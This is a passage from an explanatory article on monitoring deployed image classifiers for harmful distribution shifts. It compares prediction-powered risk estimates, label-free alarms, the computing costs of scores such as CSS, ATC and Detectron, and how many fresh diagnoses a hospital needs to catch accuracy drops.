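Later methods are designed to need fewer labels or none. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with predicted ones. Its alarm goes off when the estimated rate of large errors exceeds the rate in labelled calibration data by more than a tolerance plus corrections for uncertainty and repeated checks. The method controls false alarms well in the paper's experiments, but its error predictions depend on the old relation between inputs and labels.

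*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses both kinds of data. The general idea behind prediction-powered estimates is

error = predicted error on all inputs + (true error − predicted error on the labelled ones)

If a second model predicts 8% error on 1,000 unlabelled photographs, 100 labelled ones can be used to correct that figure. If the second model predicts 9% error on the labelled photographs and the true error is 15%, its prediction there is 6 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 6 = 14%. Because the labelled photographs correct the prediction's bias, the estimate remains valid even after a concept shift. Good predictions reduce the estimate's variance.

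In one experiment, a small ResNet classified images with gradually increasing noise. The true risk crossed the safety limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor using only unlabelled data never raised one in the period tested, even though added noise is a covariate shift, which such a monitor should be able to detect. Using the classifier's own outputs as the predictions also moved the alarm earlier, from step 790 to about 760.

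### Computing costs

*Inside-Out* gives timings for a ViT-B/16 on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. A forward pass over 32 images takes 123 milliseconds, and extracting a circuit from them with EAP-IG takes 1,585 milliseconds. Plain EAP is about five times faster. Comparing the circuits takes another 52 milliseconds per circuit. The table scales these timings to 1,000 images and adds Ginsberg's Detectron, which trains classifiers to disagree with the deployed model.

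| Score | Computation for a batch |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, ATC, suitability filter | About 4 seconds for the forward pass, which the hospital runs anyway |
| CSS with EAP | About 10 seconds |
| CSS with EAP-IG | About 50 seconds |
| Detectron | Training five classifiers, after training 500 for calibration |

The Detectron's training runs can be short, but its calibration holds for only one batch size. ProjNorm also requires training, and took about 30 times as long to compute as the dispersion score in the tests described earlier.

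For a hospital that checks one batch a day, even the slower version of CSS takes under a minute of computing. A robot that needs a warning during each movement can't wait that long, but *Streaming Failure Forecasting* adds only about 2 milliseconds per call. On the ImageNet sets, CSS's extra computing time brings very little improvement over ATC. The summary of *Inside-Out* lists rank correlations with accuracy of 0.961 for CSS and 0.957 for ATC.

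### Fresh labels on a schedule

No alarm that works without labels can detect a pure concept shift, so the hospital needs new diagnoses at regular intervals, even when every other score looks normal.

In the two-group example, a hospital that labels 25 randomly chosen patients a week will have the 22 labels needed to detect the fall from 90% to 69.1% within the first week, but will take a year to collect the 1,300 needed to detect the fall to 87.6%. If it suspects group B and labels only patients in that group, it needs about 120 labels and can finish in five weeks. Testing every week raises all of these numbers, as explained above.

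Internal measurements can help the hospital decide which photographs to label. Suppose 100 of the month's 1,000 photographs have unusual representations. Specialists label 25 of those and 25 of the other 900, and find 10 errors among the unusual ones and 2 among the rest. Weighting each group by its share of the month's photographs gives an estimated error rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.2%, whereas counting all 50 equally would give 24%. The hospital learns more about the unusual photographs than it would from a random sample of 50, which would include only about five of them. It still has to label some ordinary photographs each month, because a change in diagnostic criteria could change their correct labels without changing their representations.
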